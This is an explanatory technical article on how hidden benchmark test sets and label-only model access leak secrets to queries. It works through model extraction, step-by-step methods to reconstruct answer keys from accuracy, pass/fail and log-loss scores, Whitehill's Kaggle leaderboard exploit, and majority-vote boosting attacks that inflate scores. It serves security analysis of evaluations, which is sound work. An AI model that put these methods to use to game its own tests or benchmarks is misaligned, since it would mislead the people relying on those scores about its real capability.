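# Benchmark secrecy as a security boundary: what hidden test sets and label-only access can and cannot protect

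## What is kept secret and what can still be queried

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare systems. The method relies on splitting the data, training on one part and testing on the other, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls one simple trick. Test scores are much less informative once developers have tuned their systems to the test data, so operators often withhold the answers, and sometimes the questions too. The withheld material is called the *hidden test set*.

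An operator cannot block all use of the test set, because then it could not measure anything. Entrants submit predictions or whole systems, and a server grades them and returns some result. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which participants repeatedly evaluate their models on the hidden test set and use the feedback to improve them. For *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gathered over one hundred such contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform.

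Companies that sell access to a trained model are in a similar position. They keep the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, on their own servers and let customers send inputs and read outputs. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) give two reasons for this secrecy in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. The first is that models are expensive to develop. They cite a 340-million-parameter Google model that cost 61,000 dollars in hardware per training run, and add that finding a good design often costs more than the final training. The second is that someone who steals a copy can study it to prepare attacks on the original model or on the privacy of the people in its training data.

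Owners differ both in what they hide and in what they send back.

| What the owner hides | What comes back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | A score | A contest publishes 50,000 photographs, keeps the correct labels, and returns the share that an entrant labelled correctly |
| Questions and answers | A rank | Entrants upload a program, the operator runs it on unseen problems, and the entrant learns only its place in the table |
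| The grading rule | Pass or fail | A programming exercise states the task, and a set of unseen checks accepts or rejects the code |
| Model weights | A label with confidence values | A photo service returns "dog, 83%; cat, 17%" |
| Model weights and confidence values | A label | The same service returns "dog" |

Computer scientists use the word *oracle* for a system that anyone can query but not look inside. A *score oracle* is any service that takes a submission and returns a number computed on a hidden test set.

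The last two rows of the table differ in how much of the classifier's output the customer sees, which matters a great deal for attacks. A classifier first computes one raw number per class, z₁ to z_K, called the *logits*. Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with softmax, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and pick the class with the largest value. *Soft-label access* lets the customer see the logits, the probabilities or some other confidence value. *Hard-label access* returns only the final decision, such as a class name or a pass/fail verdict. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that users usually do not see logits, and that hard labels reveal strictly less than logits do.

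### One oracle, two uses

A *query* is one submission to a benchmark or one input to a model, together with the answer that comes back. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) treat a benchmark's secret as the list of correct labels y = (y₁, …, yₙ), a submission as a list of guesses q = (q₁, …, qₙ), and the answer as the accuracy, which is the fraction of positions where the two lists agree. When the secret is instead a model's weights, a customer sends an input x and gets back the class with the largest logit. This reverses the benchmark case, where the entrant sends a model and the data is secret.

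For yes/no questions the resemblance is exact. If each answer is written as +1 or −1, the product of a guess and the true answer is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The sum of these products over n questions, q·y, is 2a − n, where a is the number of correct guesses, so the accuracy is 1/2 + (q·y)/2n. If the operator withholds the accuracy and announces only whether it reaches a pass mark t, the entrant passes exactly when q·y ≥ (2t − 1)n. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 60%, that means q·y ≥ 20.

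But a rule that multiplies inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold is a linear classifier, the simplest kind there is. So a private pass/fail test on yes/no questions *is* a label-only classifier, and its secret weights are the answer key. (The benchmark entrant has less freedom, since every entry of q has to be +1 or −1, while attackers on models usually assume they can send any real numbers they like.)

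This is why one theory can cover both leaderboards and models, and why people working on either keep encountering older puzzles. Feldman and colleagues relate their score oracle to the board game Mastermind and to the problem of finding counterfeit coins with a spring scale. Ito and colleagues, who come from cryptography, compare a neural network to a cipher. Both alternate linear and nonlinear steps, and both contain a hidden quantity, the cipher's key or the network's weights, that an attacker tries to work out by querying an oracle.

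Queries are *adaptive* when the attacker chooses them based on earlier answers. An attack's *query complexity* is the number of queries it needs as a function of the secret's size.

A team can adapt its model to a test set without any bad intent. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) traces the problem to the point when a team modifies its model because of a score it has seen. The model then depends on the test data, and its public score can keep rising while its true performance stays the same. This is *test-set overfitting*, where a system scores higher on one test set than it would on fresh questions of the same kind. Feldman and colleagues measure it as the difference between the two accuracies. They also show that if an analyst fixes k submissions in advance, the error in the scores on n questions is of order √(log k / n), but if the analyst adapts submissions to earlier scores,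 the error can reach order √(k/n) in the worst case. For 1,000 submissions to a 10,000-question test, these errors are about 3 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constants.

### What counts as a copy

*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. How much the attacker has to achieve depends on the copy's purpose, and Jagielski and colleagues sort these goals into grades.

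The easiest goal is *task accuracy*, which means the copy does the job about as well as the original, whether or not it makes the same mistakes. This is enough for a thief who wants a free substitute for a paid service. *Fidelity* means the copy gives the same answers as the original, including its errors. The two goals differ whenever the original is imperfect. If the original is right on 90% of inputs, a model that is always right agrees with it on only 90%. Fidelity is the better goal for someone testing an attack on a copy first, because an input that makes a faithful copy fail is more likely to make the original fail too.

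*Functionally equivalent extraction* is stricter still. Jagielski and colleagues require the copy to agree with the original on every possible input, which nobody can check by testing. Ito and colleagues use a testable version, in which the two models must give the same label with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution. The choice of distribution matters because two networks may agree on nearly every photograph of a handwritten digit but disagree widely on random noise, or the other way round.

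Queries cannot reveal a network's exact weights, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In a network built from ReLU units (which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero), doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. So does reordering the units in a layer along with their connections, or adding a unit that never switches on. Hard labels add to the ambiguity, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes no label. "Recovered weights" therefore always means weights up to changes of this sort, which is all a thief needs.

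The goals of benchmark entrants can be ranked in a similar but rougher way. An entrant may want only a higher score, or may want the answer key, which can be reconstructed from reported scores.

### How much one answer can carry

An answer that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. A test with n questions has n + 1 possible scores, from 0 to n correct, so an exact accuracy carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For the 50,000 images of the ImageNet test set, a standard image-recognition benchmark, the limit is 15.6 bits. If the operator rounds the score to a whole percentage point, there are only 101 possible values, which limits the score to 6.7 bits however large the test is. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries up to 10 bits, and a pass/fail result carries up to one. Soft labels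 can carry far more, since ten logits at double precision take up 640 bits, though not all of those bits need be informative.

These limits apply to each query, so the total depends on how often the operator lets people submit. After k exact scores, an entrant may hold up to k·log₂(n + 1) bits. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions whose answers are as unpredictable as coin flips, so that the key holds 100 bits. With exact scores, no method can guarantee recovering the whole key in fewer than 16 queries. With pass/fail results, the minimum is 100. Hiding the score therefore gives some protection by making the minimum about six times larger, but an entrant can quickly make 100 submissions if the server accepts them all day.

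An attacker may also need far more queries than the minimum. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a founding text of computer security, uses the example of a four-letter password. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, or 18.8 bits, and a login prompt returns one bit per attempt, so the minimum is 19 attempts. But the attacker may need all 456,976, because each refusal eliminates only one candidate and so carries almost no information. If the prompt replied "earlier in the alphabet" or "later", 19 attempts would be enough. Both prompts return one bit per attempt, so the password's security depends on whether the attacker can find questions that split the remaining possibilities roughly in half.

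A neural network can be hard to learn from queries even when the attacker sees its full logits. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero everywhere except on a tiny fraction of inputs, which the attacker must search for. If each input feature can take p values, a network like this with 3k units per layer requires on the order of pᵏ queries, which is over four billion for 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and k = 4. These networks are designed to be difficult, however, and an attack on an ordinary trained network can assume an easier target. An exact benchmark score is much easier to exploit, since it gives partial credit for every correct guess.

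### When a secret is a security boundary

In computer security, calling something a "boundary" implies a promise. Under its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft considers whether each reported flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or a security feature, and whether it is severe enough to fix. Microsoft defines a boundary, in a passage quoted by Threatpost, as a logical separation between the code and data of domains that the system trusts to different degrees, such as the core of the operating system and the programs that users run. It notes that defence-in-depth features, which add extra layers of protection, may have limitations by design. Hiding a model's confidence values might be useful as an extra layer without qualifying as a boundary.

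An attacker can use the access that a benchmark already allows. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that an "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. They also mentioned systems that release certain statistics about a body of data but withhold the individual items, and noted that people might infer those items without ever having direct access to them. Decades later, this is a fair description of a leaderboard, which publishes scores computed on a hidden test set.

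Two of their design principles provide a test. The first, open design, goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second rule, as quoted in Petitcolas (2023), *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Only the key should have to stay secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". For a benchmark, this means assuming that the attacker knows the scoring formula, the number of questions and the submission rules. Ito and colleagues make a similar assumption about models, where the attacker knows how many layers and units the network has and lacks only the weights.

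The second idea is the *work factor*, the effort needed to get past a protection compared with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password can therefore be a boundary against some attackers but not others. Someone typing guesses at a terminal might find 456,976 attempts prohibitive, but a computer that tries a million per second needs less than half a second.

Together these imply that **secrecy is a security boundary only if an attacker who knows everything except the secret itself would still find the attack impractical.** For an oracle, the attacker's burden is roughly the query complexity multiplied by the money, waiting time and risk of detection each query involves. At five submissions a day, the 100 pass/fail queries in the example above would take at least 20 days, or two days for someone with ten accounts. Whether that is impractical depends on what the prize is worth. A security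 claim with neither a query count nor a submission limit is therefore hard to assess.

Saltzer and Schroeder note that people used to military security often object to fully open design. They hold that even a sound mechanism should keep its design secret, because secrecy makes penetration harder and, especially, more likely to be detected. That reasoning seems right, if incomplete, although *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to argue that obscured systems end up suffering more successful attacks. Any extra difficulty a secret design creates for attackers lasts only until somebody learns the design.

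Test sets and model weights are also harder to replace than keys. Kerckhoffs's third rule requires keys to be easy to change, and Petitcolas draws a general lesson from the two rules: every secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. A cipher key is easy to replace because it is a short string of random digits. A large test set may take months of expert work to build, and scores on a new one can't be compared directly with earlier scores. Replacing a model's weights means paying for training again, and anyone who stole the old weights still has a working copy of the old model.

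Replacing a secret also requires the owner to know that it has been compromised. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a commander who learns that the enemy has a tactical plan and makes the stolen plan worthless by adopting a new one. They compare this kind of protection to a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a burglar can break into only by leaving visible damage. An attack through queries may leave no such evidence, because the operator's logs contain submissions and answers, just as they do during honest use.

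## Reconstructing hidden test labels from reported scores

An entrant can top a leaderboard without any system that does the task, by submitting made-up answers and working out the correct answers from the scores. Suppose a contest has n yes/no questions, with each correct answer recorded as 1 or 0, and the server reports exactly how many answers in each submission were right. The entrant knows which submitted answer goes with which question, but doesn't start out knowing any of the correct answers.

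### Counting the ones in a group

The entrant first submits 0 for every label. If w of the n hidden labels are 1, this submission gets n − w right, so the entrant can compute w from the score.

Next the entrant picks a group S of questions, answers 1 on those, and leaves 0 everywhere else. Write |S| for the size of the group and w_S for the number of ones that the key has inside it. The all-zero submission was right |S| − w_S times inside the group, and the new one is right w_S times. Outside the group nothing has changed. The score therefore moves by 2w_S − |S|, which rearranges to

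w_S = (|S| + new score − all-zero score) / 2.

For example, if the all-zero submission gets 57 questions right, and changing the answers to 1 on a group of ten questions raises the score to 61, the group contains (10 + 4)/2 = 7 ones. If the server reports a percentage, the entrant first converts it to the number of correct answers.

So every submission after the first counts the ones in a group of the entrant's choosing. With groups of one question each, 100 labels would take 100 submissions (the total w gives away the last label). Overlapping groups do better. Take four questions with labels y₁ to y₄, and count the ones in {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}:

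A = y₁ + y₂ + y₄  
B = y₁ + y₃ + y₄  
C = y₂ + y₃ + y₄

The three counts add up to 2(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) + 3y₄, which is odd exactly when y₄ is 1. The entrant can then subtract 3y₄ from the sum and halve the result to get t = y₁ + y₂ + y₃. The remaining labels are y₃ = t + y₄ − A, y₂ = t + y₄ − B and y₁ = t + y₄ − C. For example, if the counts are 2, 1 and 2, their sum is 5, so y₄ = 1 and t = 1, and the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1.

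Three submissions therefore determine four labels. A test of 100 questions splits into 25 blocks of four, so recovering every label takes 75 submissions, or 76 including the all-zero one.

This trick is older than machine-learning benchmarks. Erdős and Rényi (1963), in *On Two Problems of Information Theory*, described it as a way to find counterfeit coins with a spring scale, which shows the exact weight of any pile. They tabulated the three weighings for four coins and found that all 16 arrangements of good and false coins gave different results. Their second problem is to guess an unknown sequence of 0s and 1s by proposing test sequences and learning only the number of places where each one matches, which is an accuracy score.

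### How few scores are enough

The counting argument from the previous section puts the minimum at n/log₂(n + 1) submissions, which for 100 questions is 16, far below 76.

Larger blocks close much of the gap by hiding extra labels in the parity of a sum, as with y₄ above. Take two blocks of four questions, X and Y, and three spare questions. The entrant first counts the ones in all of Y. Then, for each of the three groups used above, the entrant makes two counts. The first covers the group within X, the matching group within Y, and one spare question. The second covers the group within X and the *rest* of Y. The sum of these two counts is twice the group's count in X, plus the total for Y, plus the spare label. After the entrant subtracts the total for Y, an odd remainder means that the spare label is 1. Subtracting the spare label and halving the result gives the group's count in X, and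 the second count then gives the group's count in Y. In this way, 7 counts reveal 11 labels, and each further doubling of the block size adds roughly half a label per count.

*On a combinatorial problem in number theory* (Lindström, 1965) gives a design that needs slightly fewer counts. It recovers 12 labels from 7 counts, 32 from 15, and 80 from 31. For 100 labels it needs 39 counts, so an entrant could recover all 100 with 40 submissions.

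For large n, the number of counts approaches 2n/log₂ n. Erdős and Rényi had already proved that no list of submissions fixed in advance can beat this. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) explains the factor of 2. A score could take any of n + 1 values, but it nearly always falls in a window about √n wide when the key is random. It therefore carries only about half of the log₂ n bits that the simple counting argument allows.

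For 1,000 questions, simple counting gives a minimum of 101 submissions. The formula 2n/log₂ n gives about 200, but it is only the leading term. For a list of submissions fixed in advance, Kjos-Hanssen's explicit lower bound is 180, and Lindström's design needs 253, including the all-zero submission. An entrant who adapts each submission to earlier scores might need fewer than 180, but never fewer than 101.

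The entrant also has to decode the scores. Enough random submissions would determine the key too, but finding the key that fits all the scores might require searching 2ⁿ candidates. Bshouty's *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale* notes that Lindström's design allows decoding in polynomial time, and gives a simpler design that uses Fourier transforms. So computation is no real obstacle for yes/no questions.

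Bshouty also shows that recovering an answer key takes fewer submissions when one label is rare. Suppose a medical screening test has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. An all-zero submission reveals the number of cases. The entrant can then split the patients into halves, count the cases in one half, get the other count by subtraction, discard any group with no cases, and keep splitting. This takes about d·log₂(n/d) counts for d cases among n patients, or 664 here. Bshouty's faster algorithm combines many of these counts into one submission, and its leading term is 2d·log₂(n/d)/log₂ d, or about 200 submissions. A balanced key of the same length would need around 1,500.

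Labels are harder for an entrant to recover when there are more than two classes, because a wrong answer no longer reveals the right one. Changing an answer from "cat" to "dog" doesn't change the score if the picture shows a horse. This problem is equivalent to the board game Mastermind, with questions as positions and classes as colours, but without the game's hints about correct colours in the wrong places. *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (2012) recounts that Chvátal determined the number of guesses needed up to a constant factor in 1983, for cases with substantially fewer colours than positions. Martinsson and Su did the same for larger numbers of colours in *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020). With n positions and k colours, the number of guesses needed is of order n·log k/log n + k.

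The constants matter in practice. For 1,000 questions with ten classes, the counting minimum in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022), n·log k/log(n + 1), is 334 submissions. Chvátal's explicit formula, as given in *Playing Mastermind on quantum computers* (2022), gives about 2,300 for the same test. For ImageNet's 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, even the minimum is about 32,000 submissions, ten times the minimum for a yes/no test of that length. Reconstructing all of ImageNet's labels therefore looks infeasible under a normal submission limit.

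### When the server returns only pass or fail

Suppose the server hides the score and reports only whether a submission reached the pass mark. Most changes to a submission will then leave the result the same. But if a submission scores exactly the pass mark, one more mistake makes it fail. An entrant with such a submission can test its answers one at a time by changing each and checking whether the submission still passes.

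To find one, the entrant needs a submission that passes and another that fails. If the pass mark is above 50%, reversing every answer in a passing submission produces a failing one, because a score of a out of n becomes n − a. If the entrant changed the failing submission into the passing submission one answer at a time, the verdict would have to switch from fail to pass somewhere along the way. Binary search finds such a place. The entrant submits the halfway point, keeps a half that starts with a fail and ends with a pass, and repeats. For 1,000 questions, this takes 10 submissions.

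The search ends with two submissions that differ in one answer, one failing and one passing. If the pass mark is T correct answers, the failing one must have T − 1 right and the passing one T. Starting from the passing one, the entrant reverses a single other answer. If that answer was right, the score drops to T − 1 and the submission fails; if it was wrong, the score rises to T + 1 and the submission passes. The entrant thus learns the label from the verdict, then restores the original answer and repeats the test on the next question.

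The search has already revealed one label, so recovering the whole key takes 10 + 999 = 1,009 submissions, close to the minimum of 1,000 for one-bit verdicts. Lindström's design needed 253 with exact scores, so hiding the exact score made the attack about four times longer. In general the factor is about ½ log₂ n for a test of n questions, which is only about 8 for 50,000 questions.

A similar attack works on multiple-choice tests. If a test has 1,000 questions with four options each and a pass mark of 600, an entrant can start from a submission with exactly 600 right and change one answer at a time. The submission fails only when the changed answer was correct, so this identifies the 600 correct answers. For the other 400 questions, the entrant switches to the neighbouring submission with 599 right, where correcting any one mistake produces a pass. Each question has three options left, so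 two tries are enough, and this step adds at most 800 submissions.

But this method requires a passing submission to start from. On a yes/no test with 100 questions and a pass mark of 60, random guessing passes about 2.8% of the time, so an entrant can expect a pass after about 35 tries. With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 600, the chance is about 1 in 7 billion. Until the first pass, the entrant is much like someone guessing a password. A long pass/fail test therefore protects well against people who cannot do the task, but does little to stop people who can do it moderately well and want a perfect score.

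If the pass mark is 100%, only a submission identical to the answer key passes, so there is nothing left to reconstruct after a pass. Programming exercises that require every hidden check to succeed are close to this case, at least if the server doesn't reveal which check failed.

### Scores that grade probabilities

Many contests ask for probabilities and grade them with *log-loss*, the average of −ln p over all questions, where p is the probability the entrant gave to the correct answer. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a perfect score is 0. Organisers like it because it rewards entrants for reporting their true confidence, but it also gives them much more control over what the score reveals.

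To see why, suppose that the entrant gives question i a probability uᵢ of being a 1. The question adds −ln uᵢ to the total if its label is 1, and −ln(1 − uᵢ) if its label is 0. The difference between these is a weight, wᵢ = ln(uᵢ/(1 − uᵢ)), which the entrant can choose freely. So

n × loss = −Σ ln(1 − uᵢ) − (sum of wᵢ over the questions whose label is 1).

The entrant knows the first term, so the score reveals the total weight of the questions whose label is 1. Accuracy gives every question in a group the same weight, so it reveals only a count. Here the entrant can choose a different weight for each question, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for four questions. Every subset of these weights has a different sum, so a total of 5 can only mean that the first and third labels are 1.

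Whitehill (2018), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this weakness in a 2017 Kaggle competition on classifying cervical scans for cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images in three classes, and the server returned the log-loss on all of them up to five times a day. He never trained a classifier. In each submission, he gave near-certain probabilities to the labels he had already recovered. He gave each class a probability of one third on the images he wasn't yet probing, so they added a known amount to the loss whatever their labels were. He used carefully chosen probabilities on a batch of up to six images, then checked which of the up to 3⁶ = 729 possible labellings matched the score.

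He spent 2 submissions on single images and 30 on batches of four, then used batches of six. On that schedule, recovering the labels takes 97 submissions, or 20 days at five a day. His final log-loss was 0.00000. Several other entrants had the same score, and Kaggle ranked him 4th out of 848.

The organisers had meant the first stage mostly as feedback, however, and they decided the prizes on a larger test set, of which the 512 images made up only a quarter. Whitehill had left his probabilities at one third on the rest, and he dropped to 225th. (This still put him ahead of 623 entries.)

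Log-loss saved Whitehill few submissions compared with accuracy. Six labels with three classes hold 9.5 bits, while an exact accuracy on 512 images carries at most 9.0, so the minimum for accuracy, from counting bits, would have been 91 submissions. Log-loss mainly made the attack easy, because he could recover the labels six at a time and check each batch instantly. Reaching the minimum with accuracy scores would need an ideal design, which nobody has for three classes.

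Whitehill stopped at batches of six images because of limited precision. Contest servers often reject probabilities below a minimum such as 10⁻¹⁵, so one image can add at most 34.5 to the total loss. All the possible labellings of a batch have to fit within that range, and their number triples with each added image. For six images, Whitehill found probabilities that kept any two labellings at least 0.0015 apart in average loss, but for seven he never got a gap above 0.0001. Rounding a score to five decimals can change it by up to 0.000005. Because the score averages over 512 images, that becomes an error of about 0.0004 in the average over six, which is small enough to tell the labellings of six images apart but too large for seven.

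### One score for the whole key

With unlimited precision, a single log-loss score can reveal every label. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove this with prime numbers in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021). The entrant chooses each probability so that uᵢ/(1 − uᵢ) is a different prime, which makes the weights logarithms of primes. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the primes, so the score determines the product of the primes whose labels are 1. Since every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, that product identifies the labels.

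In the paper's example with five questions, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, so the entrant submits probabilities of 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. If the reported loss is 0.747 (exactly, one fifth of ln(2304/55)), multiplying it by −5 and exponentiating gives 55/2304. Multiplying that by the product of the probabilities' denominators, 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912, gives 165. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth labels are 1. For more than two classes, the method uses a different power of the prime for each class.

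On an ordinary computer using standard 64-bit numbers, the one-score attack recovered every label on tests of up to 10 questions, but never the full answer key on tests of more than 47. On 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, one score recovered 49% of the labels, no better than guessing. Spreading the attack over 5,000 submissions, at five labels each, recovered all 25,000 labels with about 50 milliseconds of computing.

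The paper also gives a formula for the number of submissions needed at a given precision, but it seems too optimistic. It implies that with 64-bit arithmetic, the algorithm would extract about 3,000 labels from each score, although a 64-bit number cannot carry more than 64 bits of information. The proof requires the submitted probabilities to be distinguishable at the given precision, but not the returned scores. The paper's experiments fit the 64-bit limit much better.

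In theory, log-loss leaks far more than accuracy, but on a long test accuracy may leak as much in practice, or even more. Lindström's design would recover those 25,000 labels from about 4,200 exact accuracy scores. Aggarwal and colleagues used 5,000 log-loss scores in their experiment, though they did not try to minimise that number. An accuracy score can reveal more on a longer test because it has more possible values, while the number of labels one log-loss score can reveal depends mainly on the precision of the arithmetic.

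An entrant can recover labels even from noisy scores. If the server's reported loss can be off by up to τ, the entrant needs weights that keep the losses for any two keys more than 2τ apart. Doubling weights achieve this if the entrant scales them up enough. In simulations with one score and 64-bit numbers, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered 12 labels with noise of up to 0.01, 8 with noise of up to 0.1, and 6 with noise of up to 1.

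The drawback is that the weights become enormous. For just 20 questions and noise of 0.01, the largest weight is around 200,000, which requires a probability within about e^−200,000 of certainty. Any one-score attack provably needs numbers of roughly this size. With many submissions, the entrant can keep the weights smaller by probing a few labels at a time, but this has limits. If the server cuts probabilities off at 10⁻¹⁵, one label can move the average by at most 34.5/n, where n is the number of questions. With noise of 0.01, this falls below twice the noise once the test has more than about 1,700 questions, and a single score then can't determine even one label with certainty.

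*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends the attack to a broad family of losses that includes squared error. For example, if someone submits probabilities of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 for three questions, each label that is 1 instead of 0 raises the total squared error by 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 respectively. An exact total that is 0.625 higher than it would be if every label were 0 therefore means that the labels are 1, 0 and 1.

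### Scores that are only approximately right

An entrant may be able to recover the hidden labels by combining many scores, even if the scores are too coarse to reveal any single label. Dinur and Nissim proved the basic result in 2003 for databases that answer statistical questions about private records. As Feldman and colleagues summarize it, someone who gets sufficiently accurate answers to a number of random questions proportional to n can, with high probability, reconstruct n yes/no records exactly.

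For a benchmark, the argument is roughly as follows. If a test has 10,000 yes/no questions and the server rounds accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point, each score is off by at most 5 questions. If a candidate key is wrong on 1,000 labels, a random answer sheet is equally likely to match the candidate key or the true key on each of those questions, so its scores against the two keys will typically differ by about √1,000 ≈ 32 questions. That is well outside the rounding error, so most random submissions will rule the candidate out. There are vastly many candidates, but each submission eliminates most of those that remain, and a number of submissions proportional to the number of questions is enough to eliminate every key that is badly wrong.

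Candidate keys that differ from the true key in only a few labels are harder to eliminate, because their scores are almost the same as the true key's. An entrant may therefore recover nearly all of the key, which is enough to do well on a leaderboard. Privacy researchers call this *blatant non-privacy*, meaning that the attacker reconstructs a large fraction of the records.

The critical error in a reported score is around √n questions, which on this test is 100 questions, or one percentage point. If errors are much larger than that, an attacker can hardly use one random submission to distinguish the true key even from a candidate that is wrong on half the labels. Rounding to the nearest tenth of a point adds far less error than this, so it mostly makes the attack more laborious.

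### When the questions are hidden too

So far the entrant could choose each answer individually. Some operators also keep the questions secret and ask entrants to upload a program. The entrant then can't choose the answer to a specific question, but the program can still sort the questions into groups as they arrive, for example by a checksum of their text, and answer one group differently from the rest.

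The entrant doesn't know how many questions fall into a group, so they need a second submission. If a program that always answers 0 is changed to give an invalid answer throughout the group, the score drops by the number of zeros in it. Answering 1 throughout the group then reveals the number of ones. The entrant splits each mixed group using further digits of the checksum until every group contains only one kind of label. This takes about three submissions per question on average, or fewer. A program that looks up its answers by checksum would then get every question right, even though its author has never read any of them.

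Such a program would look suspicious to anyone who read its code. But Aggarwal and colleagues show that an entrant can build the log-loss attack into a neural network by adding a small extra component, so the submission looks harmless and the attack is hard to detect. Hiding the questions while returning exact scores therefore makes the attack slower and more awkward, but the operator still has to detect it or limit the number of submissions.

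## Raising a score without recovering the answers

A score on a finite test depends partly on luck, so an entrant who can submit many times can raise it by keeping the changes that happen to score higher, without being sure of any answer. Mild versions of this are hard to tell apart from ordinary model development.

### Keeping the best of many submissions

The simplest method is to make k submissions and report only the best score. Suppose that a test has n yes/no questions and that each submission is a list of coin flips. A submission gets half the questions right on average, and its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). When k is large, the highest of k independent draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the mean, so the best submission beats 50% by about

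√(2 ln k) × 1/(2√n) = √(ln k / (2n)).

For 500 submissions to a test of 10,000 questions, the formula gives a gain of 1.8 percentage points. This slightly overstates the gain at this size; the exact average is about 1.5. Further submissions add little because k appears only inside a logarithm. For 250,000 submissions, the formula gives 2.5 points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an upper bound on scoring error when entrants fix their submissions in advance. If k submissions are scored on n test examples, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For a million submissions and 10,000 examples, the chance that any score is off by more than 3 percentage points is at most about 3%.

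Real entrants choose among working models, so part of their gain may be real improvement. If the variants' true accuracies have variance τ², and chance adds an independent error with variance σ² to each score, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the typical variant is real. For models near 80% accuracy on 10,000 questions, σ is 0.4 points. If τ is also 0.4 points, half of the lead should remain on a new test. If τ is only 0.1 points, about 6% should remain.

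### Combining submissions by majority vote

Blum and Hardt's *boosting attack* gets a higher score from the same submissions by combining them. The entrant submits k random answer sheets, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote among the rest on each question. Feldman and colleagues describe a version that reverses the low-scoring sheets instead of discarding them. This works better because a sheet with 4,950 right answers out of 10,000 becomes one with 5,050 without another submission.

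The average distance of a bell-curve draw from its mean is √(2/π) standard deviations. After the reversals, the average sheet therefore beats 50% by

δ = √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn),

which is 0.4 points for 10,000 questions. Now take a single question. On average (½ + δ)k sheets answer it correctly, with a standard deviation of √k/2, so the correct answer is ahead by 2δ√k standard deviations. When this lead is small, multiplying it by the height of the bell curve at its centre, 1/√(2π), gives the increase in the chance that the majority is right:

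2δ√k / √(2π) = (1/π)√(k/n).

With 500 answer sheets and 10,000 questions, about 252 sheets are right on a typical question and 248 are wrong. The number of correct sheets varies across questions with a standard deviation of 11, so the majority is often wrong, but it is right on 57.1% of questions.

| Submissions to a 10,000-question test | Gain from keeping the best | Gain from the vote |
|---|---|---|
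| 100 | 1.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 7.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1.9 points | 14 points |

An entrant would need around 10⁴⁴ random submissions to gain 7.1 points by selection alone. The version that discards the low-scoring sheets has half as many votes to combine, so it gains about 5 points from 500 submissions. Giving more weight to sheets whose scores are further from 50% works better than a simple majority. It raises the constant from 1/π to 1/√(2π) and the gain to 8.9 points.

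The ceiling for submissions fixed in advance applies to the 500 random sheets but not to the final vote, whose answers depend on the earlier scores. One adaptive step is therefore enough to exceed the ceiling, and the entrant can prepare everything else before the contest opens.

Neither gain carries over to fresh questions. The sheets are random, so a high-scoring sheet matched this answer key by chance. On a new question, each sheet is right half the time, and so is a vote among them. Blum and Hardt showed this by simulating a contest with 12,000 labels, only 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The attack raised the score on those 4,000, while the final submission remained random on the other 8,000. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted.

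Coarse scores don't stop the attack either. Blum and Hardt prove that it works even when each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, which is about the error at which label reconstruction breaks down. Kaggle rounded its scores to 0.00001, which introduces far less error than that.

A team could take much the same kind of vote by accident if it averaged the predictions of whichever models scored best on the leaderboard. Its models would predict better than chance, so some of the improvement would be real, but the leaderboard score wouldn't show how much.

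### When questions have more possible answers

Feldman and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with m possible answers, where random guessing gets 1/m of them right. They first prove an upper bound on how much an entrant who starts with no knowledge of the labels can gain from k exact accuracy scores. The bound holds for every attack, even if the entrant can see the questions.

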